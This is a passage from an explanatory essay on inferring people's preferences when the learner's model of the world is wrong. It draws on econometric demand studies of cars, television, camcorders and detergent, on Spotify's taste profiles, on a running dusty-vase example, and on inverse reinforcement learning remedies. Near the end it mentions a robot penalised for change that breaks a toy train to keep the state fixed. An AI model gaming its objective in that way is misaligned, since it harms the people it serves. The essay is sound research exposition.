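With the uncorrected price weight, a 1 per cent price rise on a car at the median price of $8,728 (in 1983 dollars) would reduce its sales by about 0.8 per cent. With the corrected weight, sales would fall by about 1.9 per cent.

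The first figure cannot be right if carmakers set prices to maximise profit. A maker that could raise its price by 10 per cent and lose only 8 per cent of its sales would take in more money while building fewer cars, so it would already have raised the price. The uncorrected estimate put 1,494 of the 2,217 cars in this position, and the correction reduced the number to 22. This check relies on that assumption about sellers, but it doesn't require knowing what buyers really wanted.

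The weights on horsepower and air conditioning did change sign. But before the correction, both were less than one standard error from zero, so a careful learner would have concluded that buyers didn't care about these features, not that they disliked them.

The error in the price weight helps explain why air conditioning looked worthless. Suppose a car with air conditioning costs $6,000 more than a similar car without it and sells equally well, so the air conditioning must make up for the higher price. If the weight on price is −0.089 per $1,000, air conditioning needs a weight of only 0.53 to do this, but if the price weight is −0.216, it needs 1.30. A learner that underestimates how much buyers dislike high prices will therefore also underestimate how much they value the features that they pay extra for.

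### How instruments work

Berry and colleagues corrected their estimates with instruments. An instrument is something that affects a product's price but is otherwise unrelated to how much people like the product. The learner measures how much the price and people's choices or ratings each change with the instrument, then divides the change in choices or ratings by the change in price.

Suppose the shopper, whose true weights are −1 on price and +2 on quality, visits two towns whose shops stock the same goods. In one town, a bridge toll adds 0.5 to every price. Her ratings there are 0.5 lower, so the learner estimates the weight on price as −0.5 / 0.5 = −1, which is correct even though it still cannot see quality.

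The method fails if the instrument is related to quality. If quality is 0.3 higher in the toll town, her ratings there change by −0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = +0.1. The estimate is then +0.2, which again wrongly implies that she likes high prices.

For cars, the instruments came from the other models on sale. A car with few close rivals can carry a larger markup than a car with many, so two cars with similar features may have different prices. Berry and colleagues had to assume that a car's unrecorded quality is unrelated to the recorded features of any car, including its own. They call this a strong assumption, and it would fail if, for example, makers gave their most powerful cars a better finish.

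### Television: a reversed sign

*A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2009) found a clearer reversal in the television choices of 11,810 American households in 172 local markets. Each household could use an antenna, subscribe to basic or extended cable, add premium channels, or get a satellite dish. Only the cable prices varied between markets. The data included the number of channels but not the quality of the programmes.

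Petrin and Train estimated a separate weight on price for each of five income groups. Without a correction, the weight was −0.0202 for the lowest group and −0.0053 for the next. It was positive for the other three groups, which made up most of the households. The number of cable channels had a negative weight. A program that chose subscriptions using these weights would have given most households an expensive package with few channels.

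Their correction, called a control function, has two steps:

1. Predict each cable price from the service's recorded features and the instruments. The residual, which is the actual price minus the predicted one, is the part of the price that these do not explain.
2. Fit the model of household choices again with the residual as an extra feature.

If the predicted price in a town is $28 and the actual price is $32, the $4 residual suggests that the service has something attractive about it that is missing from the data. Giving the residual its own weight accounts for that attraction. The weight on price then comes from comparing services with the same residual, whose prices differ because of the factors used to predict price in the first step.

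With the correction, the weight on price was negative for every income group. It was −0.1003 for the lowest group and about 30 per cent smaller in size for the highest. The weight on cable channels became positive. The weight on the residual was also positive, as expected if the residual stands for unrecorded quality.

Both calculations used the same household choices, but the two sets of weights have opposite signs for three income groups. At least one set must therefore be inverted, whatever the households really wanted. The economic case for a negative weight on price suggests that the uncorrected set is the inverted one. The correct sign for the number of channels is less certain, because some viewers may find a long list of poor channels a nuisance.

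### How far to trust the corrected estimates

A researcher who keeps trying corrections until price has a negative weight cannot then treat the negative weight as evidence that the correction works. The researcher needs separate evidence that the instruments are valid. Petrin and Train used the average price that the same cable company charged in other markets as an instrument. This works if those prices reflect the company's costs, but not if they also reflect a national advertising campaign that made its service more popular everywhere. Petrin and Train acknowledge that such instruments are controversial.

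Petrin and Train therefore repeated the analysis with local demographics in place of the prices from other markets. The estimated dislike of high prices became stronger, as one would expect if advertising or something similar had affected the original instruments. The first correction probably restored the right sign but was too small. They also applied the method that Berry and colleagues had developed for cars, and obtained a weight of −0.0922 for the lowest income group, close to their own −0.1003. This agreement supports the calculations more than the instruments, because both methods need a source of price differences unrelated to quality.

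The estimates for cars also depend on how the model represents buyers. The corrected weights in the table imply that buyers valued standard air conditioning at about $6,000, more than two thirds of the price of the median car. Berry and colleagues included it as a stand-in for luxury in general, so much of that value probably belongs to leather seats and other equipment that came with it, a problem that correcting the weight on price did not fix.

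The simple model also assumes that all buyers have the same weights, whereas Berry and colleagues' main model lets tastes vary. In the main model, the average taste for fuel economy was not clearly different from zero, but individual buyers differed widely. A 10 per cent improvement in miles per dollar would have increased sales of small cars such as the Mazda 323 by about 10 per cent and slightly reduced sales of the least economical cars. A learner that gives everyone the average weight would overlook the strong preference among buyers of small cars.

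To test the main model, the researchers varied which features it included. The estimated gap between a BMW 735i's price and the cost of building one more ranged from $7,605 to $13,646. Expensive cars generally had larger gaps than cheap ones in every version, so this pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure. In *Identification and Estimation in Discrete Choice Demand Models*, Gandhi, Kim and Petrin later used the same data to test the assumption that unrecorded quality adds to a car's appeal separately from its price. The data contradicted this assumption. When the model allowed unrecorded quality and price to interact, buyers' estimated sensitivity to price was significantly higher, which suggests that the first correction was too small, as with television.

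Estimates can also be checked by using them to predict behaviour under new conditions. Berry and colleagues report using theirs to predict the average fuel economy of new cars after the petrol price rise of 1973. The predictions were almost exact for 1974 and 1975 but became worse from 1976, when makers introduced small, economical models that the calculation had not allowed for. This is good evidence about buyers' taste for fuel economy, but only indirect evidence about the weight they put on price.

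### Camcorders: a market that runs out of keen buyers

Missing dynamics can also distort estimates of demand. The price of a new kind of product usually falls in the years after it goes on sale, and the people who want it most buy it first. Suppose 100 households are considering a camcorder. In the first year it costs $800 and 60 of them buy one. In the second year it costs $500 and 30 more do.

If a learner treats all 100 households as possible buyers in both years, the share that buys falls from 60 to 30 per cent as the price drops, and the logit formula gives a weight on price of about +0.42 per $100. Excluding the households that already own a camcorder raises the second-year share to 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent, and changes the weight to −0.23. This still understates how much people mind paying, because the 40 remaining households were less interested than the 60 that had already bought.

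Buyers may also wait for prices to fall. Someone who would gladly pay $800 for a camcorder may not buy it now if they expect it to cost $500 next year, and a learner that doesn't account for this will infer that they hardly want one.

Gowrisankaran and Rysman (2012), in *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods*, built a model of the camcorder market that includes these processes. Its buyers differ in how much they want a camcorder, anticipate future prices and can buy again later. When all camcorder prices changed temporarily, the response over a year was about 25 per cent smaller than over the first month, because some people who put off buying when prices rise buy later in the year. A learner that took the one-month response for the lasting one would therefore overstate it by about a third but still get its sign right. Both responses come from the dynamic model, so the difference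 between them does not measure how wrong a static model's weights would be.

### Detergent: a cupboard that fills and empties

For goods that people can store, the learner's model leaves out the stock at home. Suppose a household uses one bottle of detergent a week. The price is normally $10 but drops to $8 every fourth week, when the household buys four bottles. A learner that assumes people use what they buy straight away infers extreme sensitivity to price, because the household buys four bottles at $8 and none at $10. If the price were always $8, the household would still use one bottle a week.

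*Sales and Consumer Inventory* (Hendel and Nevo, 2002) found evidence of such stockpiling in two years of supermarket scanner data. It suggested that static estimates, which ignore stockpiling, may overstate price sensitivity by up to a factor of 2 to 6. *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* (Hendel and Nevo, 2006) then fitted a full dynamic model to two years of laundry detergent purchases and compared it with a static model.

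| What the estimate measures | Static estimate compared with the dynamic one |
|---|---|
| How far a product's sales respond to its own price | 30 per cent too high |
| How far its sales respond to a rival's price | too low, by up to a factor of 5 |
| How readily people switch to buying nothing | more than 200 per cent too high |

These errors change the size of the responses but not their direction. If a 1 per cent price rise truly reduced sales by 2 per cent, the static estimate would be a fall of 2.6 per cent. The error in the last row arises because a household with a full cupboard buys nothing that week, and the static model counts this as a decision to do without detergent. The 30 per cent bias reported in 2006 is much smaller than the factors reported in 2002, which shows how strongly the measured bias depends on the model used to correct it.

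Stockpiling could reverse the sign of an inferred preference if the data covered the wrong weeks. Suppose a sale lasts two weeks, the household buys four bottles in the first week, and the recording starts in the second. The data would show no purchase at $8, then a purchase at $10 three weeks later, and a static learner would infer that the household prefers the higher price. This is unlikely with two years of data, which would include the first week of many sales.

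### Music for people who are asleep

Streaming services also infer tastes from recorded behaviour, but much of what they record continues without any further choice by the listener. Someone who falls asleep during a playlist does not skip any songs. Suppose a listener dislikes a song and, when awake, lets it finish only 20 per cent of the time. If they are asleep for half of its plays, it finishes 60 per cent of the time overall. A learner that assumes they are always listening will treat every finish as their choice. If it infers that they like any song that finishes more than half the time, it will wrongly conclude that they like this one whenever they are asleep for more than 37.5 per cent of its plays.

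Other plays are deliberate but serve a purpose that the learner does not model. Spotify keeps a "taste profile" for each user, which *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile* describes as Spotify's interpretation of their taste, based on what they listen to and how. The company acknowledges in *‘Exclude From Your Taste Profile’ Will Make Your Personalized Recommendations Even Better* that people who play music for sleeping, exercise or their children may get too many recommendations for that kind of music. It therefore lets users exclude a playlist from the profile.

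Users had described the problem on Spotify's forum. One reported getting a week of slow orchestral recommendations because they played concentration playlists at work. Another played sleep playlists at night and got lullabies during the day. Both wanted the music at one time and not at another. A profile without a feature for the occasion has to use a single weight for both times, so a weight that is right for the night can have the wrong sign for the day. These complaints show that the error happens, but not how common it is, since people with good recommendations have little reason to post.

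Such an error can last a long time. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that the engineers made the exclusion option cover past plays as well as future ones because someone who had played white noise every night for a year might otherwise have waited many months to notice a difference. Suppose this person played white noise for eight hours a night and jazz for an hour a day. White noise would make up 89 per cent of the year's listening. If the service excluded only future plays and weighted all past hours equally, white noise would still make up 80 per cent of the counted hours after another year of jazz at the same rate.

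Plays of the same tracks outside the excluded playlist still count. The engineers chose not to guess what else a user might want to leave out, "since we aren't mind readers", so the option corrects only what users notice and report. Some forum users doubted that it would be enough, and one argued that suggestions should match the current playlist rather than everything the account had ever played.

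This correction has an advantage over demand estimation because it comes from the listener and doesn't depend on an instrument. But the click to exclude music also needs interpretation. A parent may exclude nursery rhymes because they dislike them, or because they don't want them in the yearly summary they share with friends. In the second case, they may still welcome recommendations for the children. People also adapt in ways that mislead the learner further. One commenter had moved to a different app for sleep sounds, so Spotify has no record of music this person still wants at bedtime.

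## Remedies and what each needs to work

Spotify's exclusion option and the economists' instruments each correct one kind of error in one kind of data. Other remedies are more general, and we can test them simply on Alice's ten vases, three of which are dusty. A learner whose model includes dust settling by itself infers a reward of θ ≈ −2.85 for a dusty vase relative to a clean one, while a learner whose model assumes only Alice can make a vase dusty infers +1.15.

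### Inferring dynamics and reward together

When the dynamics are uncertain, a learner can estimate them along with the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) do this from recordings of a person's states and actions in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. Their program adjusts the reward weights θ_R, the dynamics θ_A that the person believes in, and the real dynamics θ_T to make the recordings as probable as possible. The person's choices depend on θ_R and θ_A, and the result of each choice depends only on θ_T.

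Recordings mostly show people doing sensible things in familiar places, so they rarely show what other actions would lead to. People's choices give some evidence about those other actions. If everyone who wants to reach a village walks around the forest, the route through it is probably slow, even if no recording shows anyone trying it.

Herman and colleagues tested the method with a simulated walker on a map made from a satellite image. A step went the intended way 80 per cent of the time on open ground but only 30 per cent of the time in the forest. The reward had two features, the brightness of the image and whether the walker had reached the goal. The method had to estimate the weights of these features and 45 parameters of the dynamics. It predicted new demonstrations better than a method that estimated the dynamics first and the reward afterwards, and it needed far fewer recordings.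 It also did better when both methods applied what they had learned to a second map.

The test favoured the program in two ways. The program could assume that the walker knew the real dynamics, so the results do not show whether it can detect a false belief. The reward also had no feature for forest, so the program did not have to work out whether the walker avoided the forest because it was slow or because they disliked trees.

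### Two explanations of the same dust

The ten vases have no recorded steps, so joint inference has much less evidence. "Dust settles and Alice dislikes it" (θ = −2.85) and "dust never settles and Alice likes it" (θ = +1.15) fit the vases equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

A prior centred on zero favours the wrong explanation, because that explanation needs the smaller weight. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether dust settles and a standard normal prior on θ. After seeing the ten vases and averaging over θ, it puts the odds at 12 to 1 that dust never settles. With more vases and the same dusty share, the odds approach 30 to 1. Prior knowledge about dust helps. If the learner starts with a 99 per cent probability that dust settles, that probability is still 89 per cent after the ten vases.

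A robot can learn whether dust settles by watching an untouched vase. If it sees a clean vase become dusty in an empty room even once, it can rule out the explanation that dust never settles. If a clean vase has a 1 per cent chance of becoming dusty at each step, a robot that watches one for 300 steps has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. Watching thirty vases for ten steps gives the same chance.

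The robot also needs a good estimate of how fast dust settles, because it can still get the sign wrong if it badly underestimates the rate. If it watched 100 clean vases for 20 steps, about 18 would become dusty, and its estimate of the rate would have a standard error of about 23 per cent.

### What watching cannot settle

Observation works here because the two explanations differ in what they imply about dust. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an ambiguity that remains even when the learner knows the dynamics and can predict everything the person will do. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour given a suitable planner, such as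 one that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

Alice may want clean vases and act accordingly, or she may want dusty vases and always do the opposite of what would produce them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every home, so observing her under other dynamics doesn't help tell them apart.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the true one. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as one in which the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.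 A realistic account of human biases needs a much longer program. These lengths depend on the programming language, and the result fails in some contrived languages, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that it holds in reasonable ones.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with science, where no data can change the relative odds of two theories that make identical predictions, but the choice between them doesn't matter in practice. With preferences the choice does matter, because a robot serving Alice would clean her vases under one explanation and make them dusty under the other.

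Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions. The Boltzmann formula contains one, that people choose what is better for them more often than what is worse. A robot can learn from observation that dust settles, but its designers have to build in the assumption that Alice cleans because she wants clean vases.

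### Planning for the worst dynamics in a range

Instead of looking for the right dynamics, a learner can prepare for a range of them. Viano and colleagues do this by adding an imaginary opponent who takes control with probability 1 − α at each step and makes the worst available move. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the learner's best policy against the opponent, and the opponent's most harmful policy, under the current reward weights.
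2. Calculate how much time the two policies together would spend in each state.
3. Raise the reward of states where the demonstrator spent more time than this, and lower the reward of states where the demonstrator spent less.

An example from their paper shows how this can help. One action leads to a good state worth +1 at every later step, and another leads to a bad state worth −1. For the demonstrator, the good action fails 10 per cent of the time and leads to the bad state, but in the learner's model it never fails. An ordinary learner that tries to match the demonstrator will therefore choose the bad action 10 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its return by 1.8, where the best and worst possible returns differ by 18. If the learner instead assumes an opponent who takes control 10 per cent of the time, it attributes the failures to the opponent, so it always chooses the good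 action and loses no return.

If the good action's failure rate in the same example rises to 60 per cent, the demonstrator usually ends up in the bad state, and an ordinary learner wrongly infers that they prefer it. A learner that assumes an opponent with 60 per cent control correctly infers that they prefer the good state, because the demonstrator can reach it 40 per cent of the time only by always trying to.

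The general guarantee is weaker than this example suggests:

loss ≤ R / (1 − γ)² × (γ d(T, T′) + 2(1 − α))

As before, R is the largest absolute reward and d is the distance between the two models of the dynamics. The last term comes from guarding against the opponent and makes this limit higher than an ordinary learner's.

Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm in five gridworlds where moves sometimes ended on a random square, up to 20 per cent of the time for the demonstrator and up to 10 per cent for the learner. The ordinary learner's return fell as the gap between the two rates grew, while the robust learner's stayed closer to the ideal. When the demonstrator's moves were reliable, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse. Underestimating 1 − α led to the same kind of decline as in the ordinary learner, and overestimating it lowered the return slightly. Viano and colleagues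 measured returns but did not check whether the inferred weights had the right signs.

The method can still fail in the ten-vase example. Viano and colleagues define the range to include every kind of change, even settling dust, but their algorithm searches only among the actions in the learner's model. If people in that model can only wipe vases or leave them alone, the opponent cannot make a vase dusty either, so the observed state remains impossible.

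If Alice can spread dust in the model, so can the opponent, who always acts to reduce whichever reward the learner is testing. Suppose the opponent controls a quarter of the vases. When the learner tests a negative θ, the opponent makes those vases dusty, which leaves little dust to attribute to Alice, and the fitted θ is −0.64. When the learner tests a positive θ, the opponent keeps those vases clean, and the fitted θ is +1.59. Both values fit the three dusty vases exactly. If the opponent controls less than about a fifth of the vases, only a positive value fits.

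### Observing the same person under several dynamics

Watching Alice sail from a second place with different odds of a calm sea helped reveal how she felt about storms. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies how far this approach can go. In its model, a person has preferences that apply to every task, and each task adds a reward that the learner knows. For example, a self-driving car may get a reward for parking, but its owner also wants it not to box in the neighbours.

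If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the lasting preferences by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose a machine makes a vase dusty or clean at the press of a button, and the learner offers Alice various payments to choose dusty. Whether she accepts a payment shows whether it outweighs her dislike of dust. If θ lies between −4 and +4, and she always takes the better option, ten offers narrow it to an interval of width 0.008. The task ends before any dust can settle, so the result has the right sign even if the learner doesn't know that dust settles. The learner therefore still meets Amin and colleagues' requirement that it know the dynamics of each task.

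More often, the tasks come from daily life. The learner then proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. Each of these surprises rules out part of the remaining range of preferences. If each of the *d* reward weights lies between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε).

With two features and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48. If a robot surprises its owner more often than that, one of its assumptions must be false, so the limit can also be used to check the assumptions while the robot runs. Amin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid surprises altogether, because the worst-case number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d × ln(1/ε).

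New tasks help only if the person's actions affect the outcome, because otherwise the learner cannot infer preferences from their choices. Similarly, the learner cannot infer the weight on a feature that no available action can change.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments, such as a robotics laboratory that can change the friction or weight of objects. Collecting demonstrations takes substantial resources, so the learner should ask for the most useful ones. It first goes through all the environments in turn. It then calculates how strongly a demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the still-uncertain parts of the reward, and asks for the next demonstration where the response would be greatest.

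They prove that after this start, the loss in the worst environment in the set shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments there are. In a new environment, a further loss may remain because some part of the reward matters there but did not affect behaviour in any of the others. More demonstrations in the old environments do not reduce this loss.

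In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each program 100 demonstrations in small random worlds with ten sets of dynamics, then measured the largest loss across 1,000 new sets of dynamics.

| How the program chose the dynamics | Training dynamics differ unevenly | Training dynamics all differ about equally |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative, from the start | 0.126 | 0.029 |
| Each in turn, then most informative | 0.136 | 0.029 |
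| Each in turn throughout | 0.196 | 0.032 |
| One set only | 0.244 | 0.182 |

In a second experiment with 100 mazes, a program that chose the most informative maze each time, from the start, did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took each maze in turn did with 100. The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than another.

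The paper also covers demonstrators who are slightly wrong about the goal, or more or less random than the learner assumes. The learner's loss then includes an amount proportional to the demonstrator's own loss, and more demonstrations never remove this extra loss. When the learner is wrong about the randomness, the upper bound on the extra loss grows with the square of the error.

This allowance does not cover errors in the dynamics. The learner has to know the dynamics under which each demonstration was given. The demonstrator must also behave as if they had the same slightly different reward everywhere. Someone who misjudges the danger of one particular path does not behave this way.

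Suppose Alice has a second home where an air filter removes all dust, so fewer than 1 per cent of her vases there would be dusty. A learner that leaves out settling dust has the right model of this home and the wrong model of the other. If it combines ten vases from each home, three of them dusty in total, it infers θ ≈ +0.27, which still has the wrong sign. With 100 vases from each home, 30 dusty in one and 1 in the other, it infers +0.30. But its model predicts 15 or 16 dusty vases in each home, far from the observed 30 and 1. The second home therefore helps a learner that checks its predictions for each home, or one that knows which home has dust.

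### Checking the model

New data from the same conditions are a weak test of the model. If the learner looked at more of Alice's rooms, it would again find about 30 per cent of the vases dusty, as the wrong model predicts. A better test changes the conditions so that the two models predict different results.

| New observation | Dusty share if dust settles | Dusty share if only Alice can make a vase dusty |
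|---|---|---|
| More rooms in the same home | 30% | 30% |
| Alice gets a duster that halves the effort of cleaning | 14% | 30% |
| Alice is away for months | 100% | 30% |

A long holiday is the best of these tests, because the wrong model gives zero probability to a vase becoming dusty while nobody is home. The duster is useful when the learner sees Alice only in her daily life. Like the holiday, Herman and colleagues' second map was a stronger test, because the program had to predict behaviour in a place where it had seen none.

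Another warning sign is that the person appears irrational. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm used this sign to detect missing features, but it doesn't help in the vase example, because the wrong model fits the behavior perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits all of these checks, which can detect a wrong model only if its predictions differ from what happens. A model in which Alice wants dust but always acts against that goal would pass every test in the table.

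### Combining kinds of feedback and asking the person

If one kind of evidence is misleading, another may correct it. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. They give each kind its own formula for how likely the feedback is under a given reward, and multiply the results:

P(reward | feedback) ∝ P(reward) × P(demonstrations | reward) × P(comparisons | reward) × P(ratings | reward) × P(stops | reward)

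Nobody has to set the weight of each kind of feedback by hand. The chance that a supervisor stops the robot at a given step is 1 − exp(−λD), where D is the reward the robot's actions have lost so far, with older losses counting less. If λ = 0.1 and D = 5, the chance is 39 per cent.

A neural network estimates the reward of each action in each state and how uncertain that estimate is. Baur and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks. They scored it on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, average scores ranged from 93.5 to 100. More kinds were not always better, since demonstrations alone scored 115.7 in a lunar landing task where all four scored 93.5.

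They then gave the program wrong assumptions about people. For example, the simulated people were noisier than the program assumed when they compared or demonstrated behaviour. In two gridworlds, the program with all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90 per cent of its score when its assumptions about comparisons, ratings or stops were wrong, while programs with only one kind kept as little as 10 per cent. Wrong assumptions about demonstrations left the combined program with only 38 to 50 per cent, about as bad as getting all four wrong. The program had only one demonstration in these gridworlds, and if it assumed too few mistakes, it probably treated some of them as deliberate choices.

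These tests involved errors about how noisy people are, not missing causal facts. In another test, Baur and colleagues changed the dynamics after the program had learned the reward, for example by adding wind and stronger gravity to the landing task. They then trained new policies on the same reward. Rewards learned from combined kinds of feedback generally held up better than those learned from a single kind, though not in every task, and all the feedback was simulated.

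In the vase example, the learner can get extra evidence by asking Alice whether she prefers a clean vase or a dusty one. Her answer doesn't depend on how vases become dusty. If she answers by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and the learner uses the wrong model of dust and the usual prior, four answers of "clean" are enough to make its estimate of θ negative. But if the learner has seen 1,000 vases, 300 of them dusty, it needs 362 such answers. The learner treats every vase as sound evidence, so enough misinterpreted data can outweigh what the person says.

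A learner that considers both models makes better use of the answers. After ten vases, the odds were 12 to 1 that dust never settles. Four answers of "clean" shift the odds to about 1.7 to 1 that it does settle, because a person who dislikes dust is unlikely to put it on her own vases. It also helps to interpret each kind of evidence separately before combining them. If the vases imply that Alice likes dust and her answers imply that she doesn't, the learner has probably misinterpreted one of them.

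### Acting cautiously

A robot can also limit the damage from a wrong inference by acting more cautiously, for example by considering several possible rewards instead of only the most likely one. Shah and colleagues developed a version of RLSP that samples many rewards, but found it relatively noisy and slow.

Considering several rewards does not help if they all come from the same wrong model of dust, because most will have the same wrong sign. Suppose instead the robot considers both explanations of the vases. The table shows how much Alice would gain or lose under each, compared with leaving the vases as they are.

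| Robot's action | Dust settles, θ = −2.85 | Dust never settles, θ = +1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the vases alone | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the three dusty vases | +8.5 | −3.5 |
| Make the other seven dusty | −19.9 | +8.1 |

A robot that maximizes the average gain will clean the vases only if it assigns a probability of at least 29 per cent to dust settling. If it put the odds at 12 to 1 against dust settling, it would make all ten vases dusty. A robot that chooses the action with the best worst case leaves the vases alone, which avoids a loss of 19.9 but gives up the 8.5 that Alice would have gained from cleaning.

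Without any assumptions about what people want, caution can reduce a robot's worst-case loss only so far. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy a robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose θ could be anything from −1 to +1 and the robot leaves *k* of the ten vases dusty. It loses up to *k* if Alice dislikes dust and up to 10 − *k* if she likes it. Its safest choice is to leave five dusty, which risks a loss of 5, half of the worst possible loss of 10.

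Another approach is to have the robot stay close to the present state. A robot penalized for any change in the number of dusty vases would try to keep exactly three dusty. If Alice wiped one, the robot could reduce its penalty by putting dust on another, just as Shah and colleagues' robot broke the toy train to keep it in place. A robot that does nothing avoids this, but if Alice relies on it for the dusting, all ten vases will become dusty.

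A robot can also pursue the inferred reward less vigorously, for example by changing only one vase a day. With the right estimate, Alice gains 2.85 on the first day instead of 8.5. With the wrong estimate, she loses 2.85 instead of 19.9 and has time to notice and stop the robot. If she doesn't stop it, all ten vases will be dusty within a week.

Caution also costs useful work, such as the apples that the robots with penalties left unpicked in the gridworlds.

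The following table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Information it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring dynamics and reward together | Unknown dynamics | Recorded steps or prior knowledge of the process | The prior favours the wrong explanation |
| Watching what happens when nobody acts | A missing background process or a wrong rate | Untouched objects and enough time | The learner misunderstands how people's actions reflect their wants |
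| Planning for the worst dynamics | Dynamics that are wrong by a limited amount | The size of the error, and modelled actions that can imitate it | No modelled action can imitate the missing process |
| Observing several environments | Rewards that look alike in one environment | The dynamics of each environment | The same process is missing from the model of each one |
| Checking predictions | Models that predict the wrong behaviour or events | Data from changed conditions | A wrong explanation makes the same predictions as the right one |
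| Combining feedback and asking | Errors in one kind of evidence | How each kind of feedback depends on the reward | Misinterpreted data outweigh the person's answers |
| Acting cautiously | Harm from a wrong inference | A set of explanations that includes the right one, or a person who can object | The dust stays and useful work remains undone |
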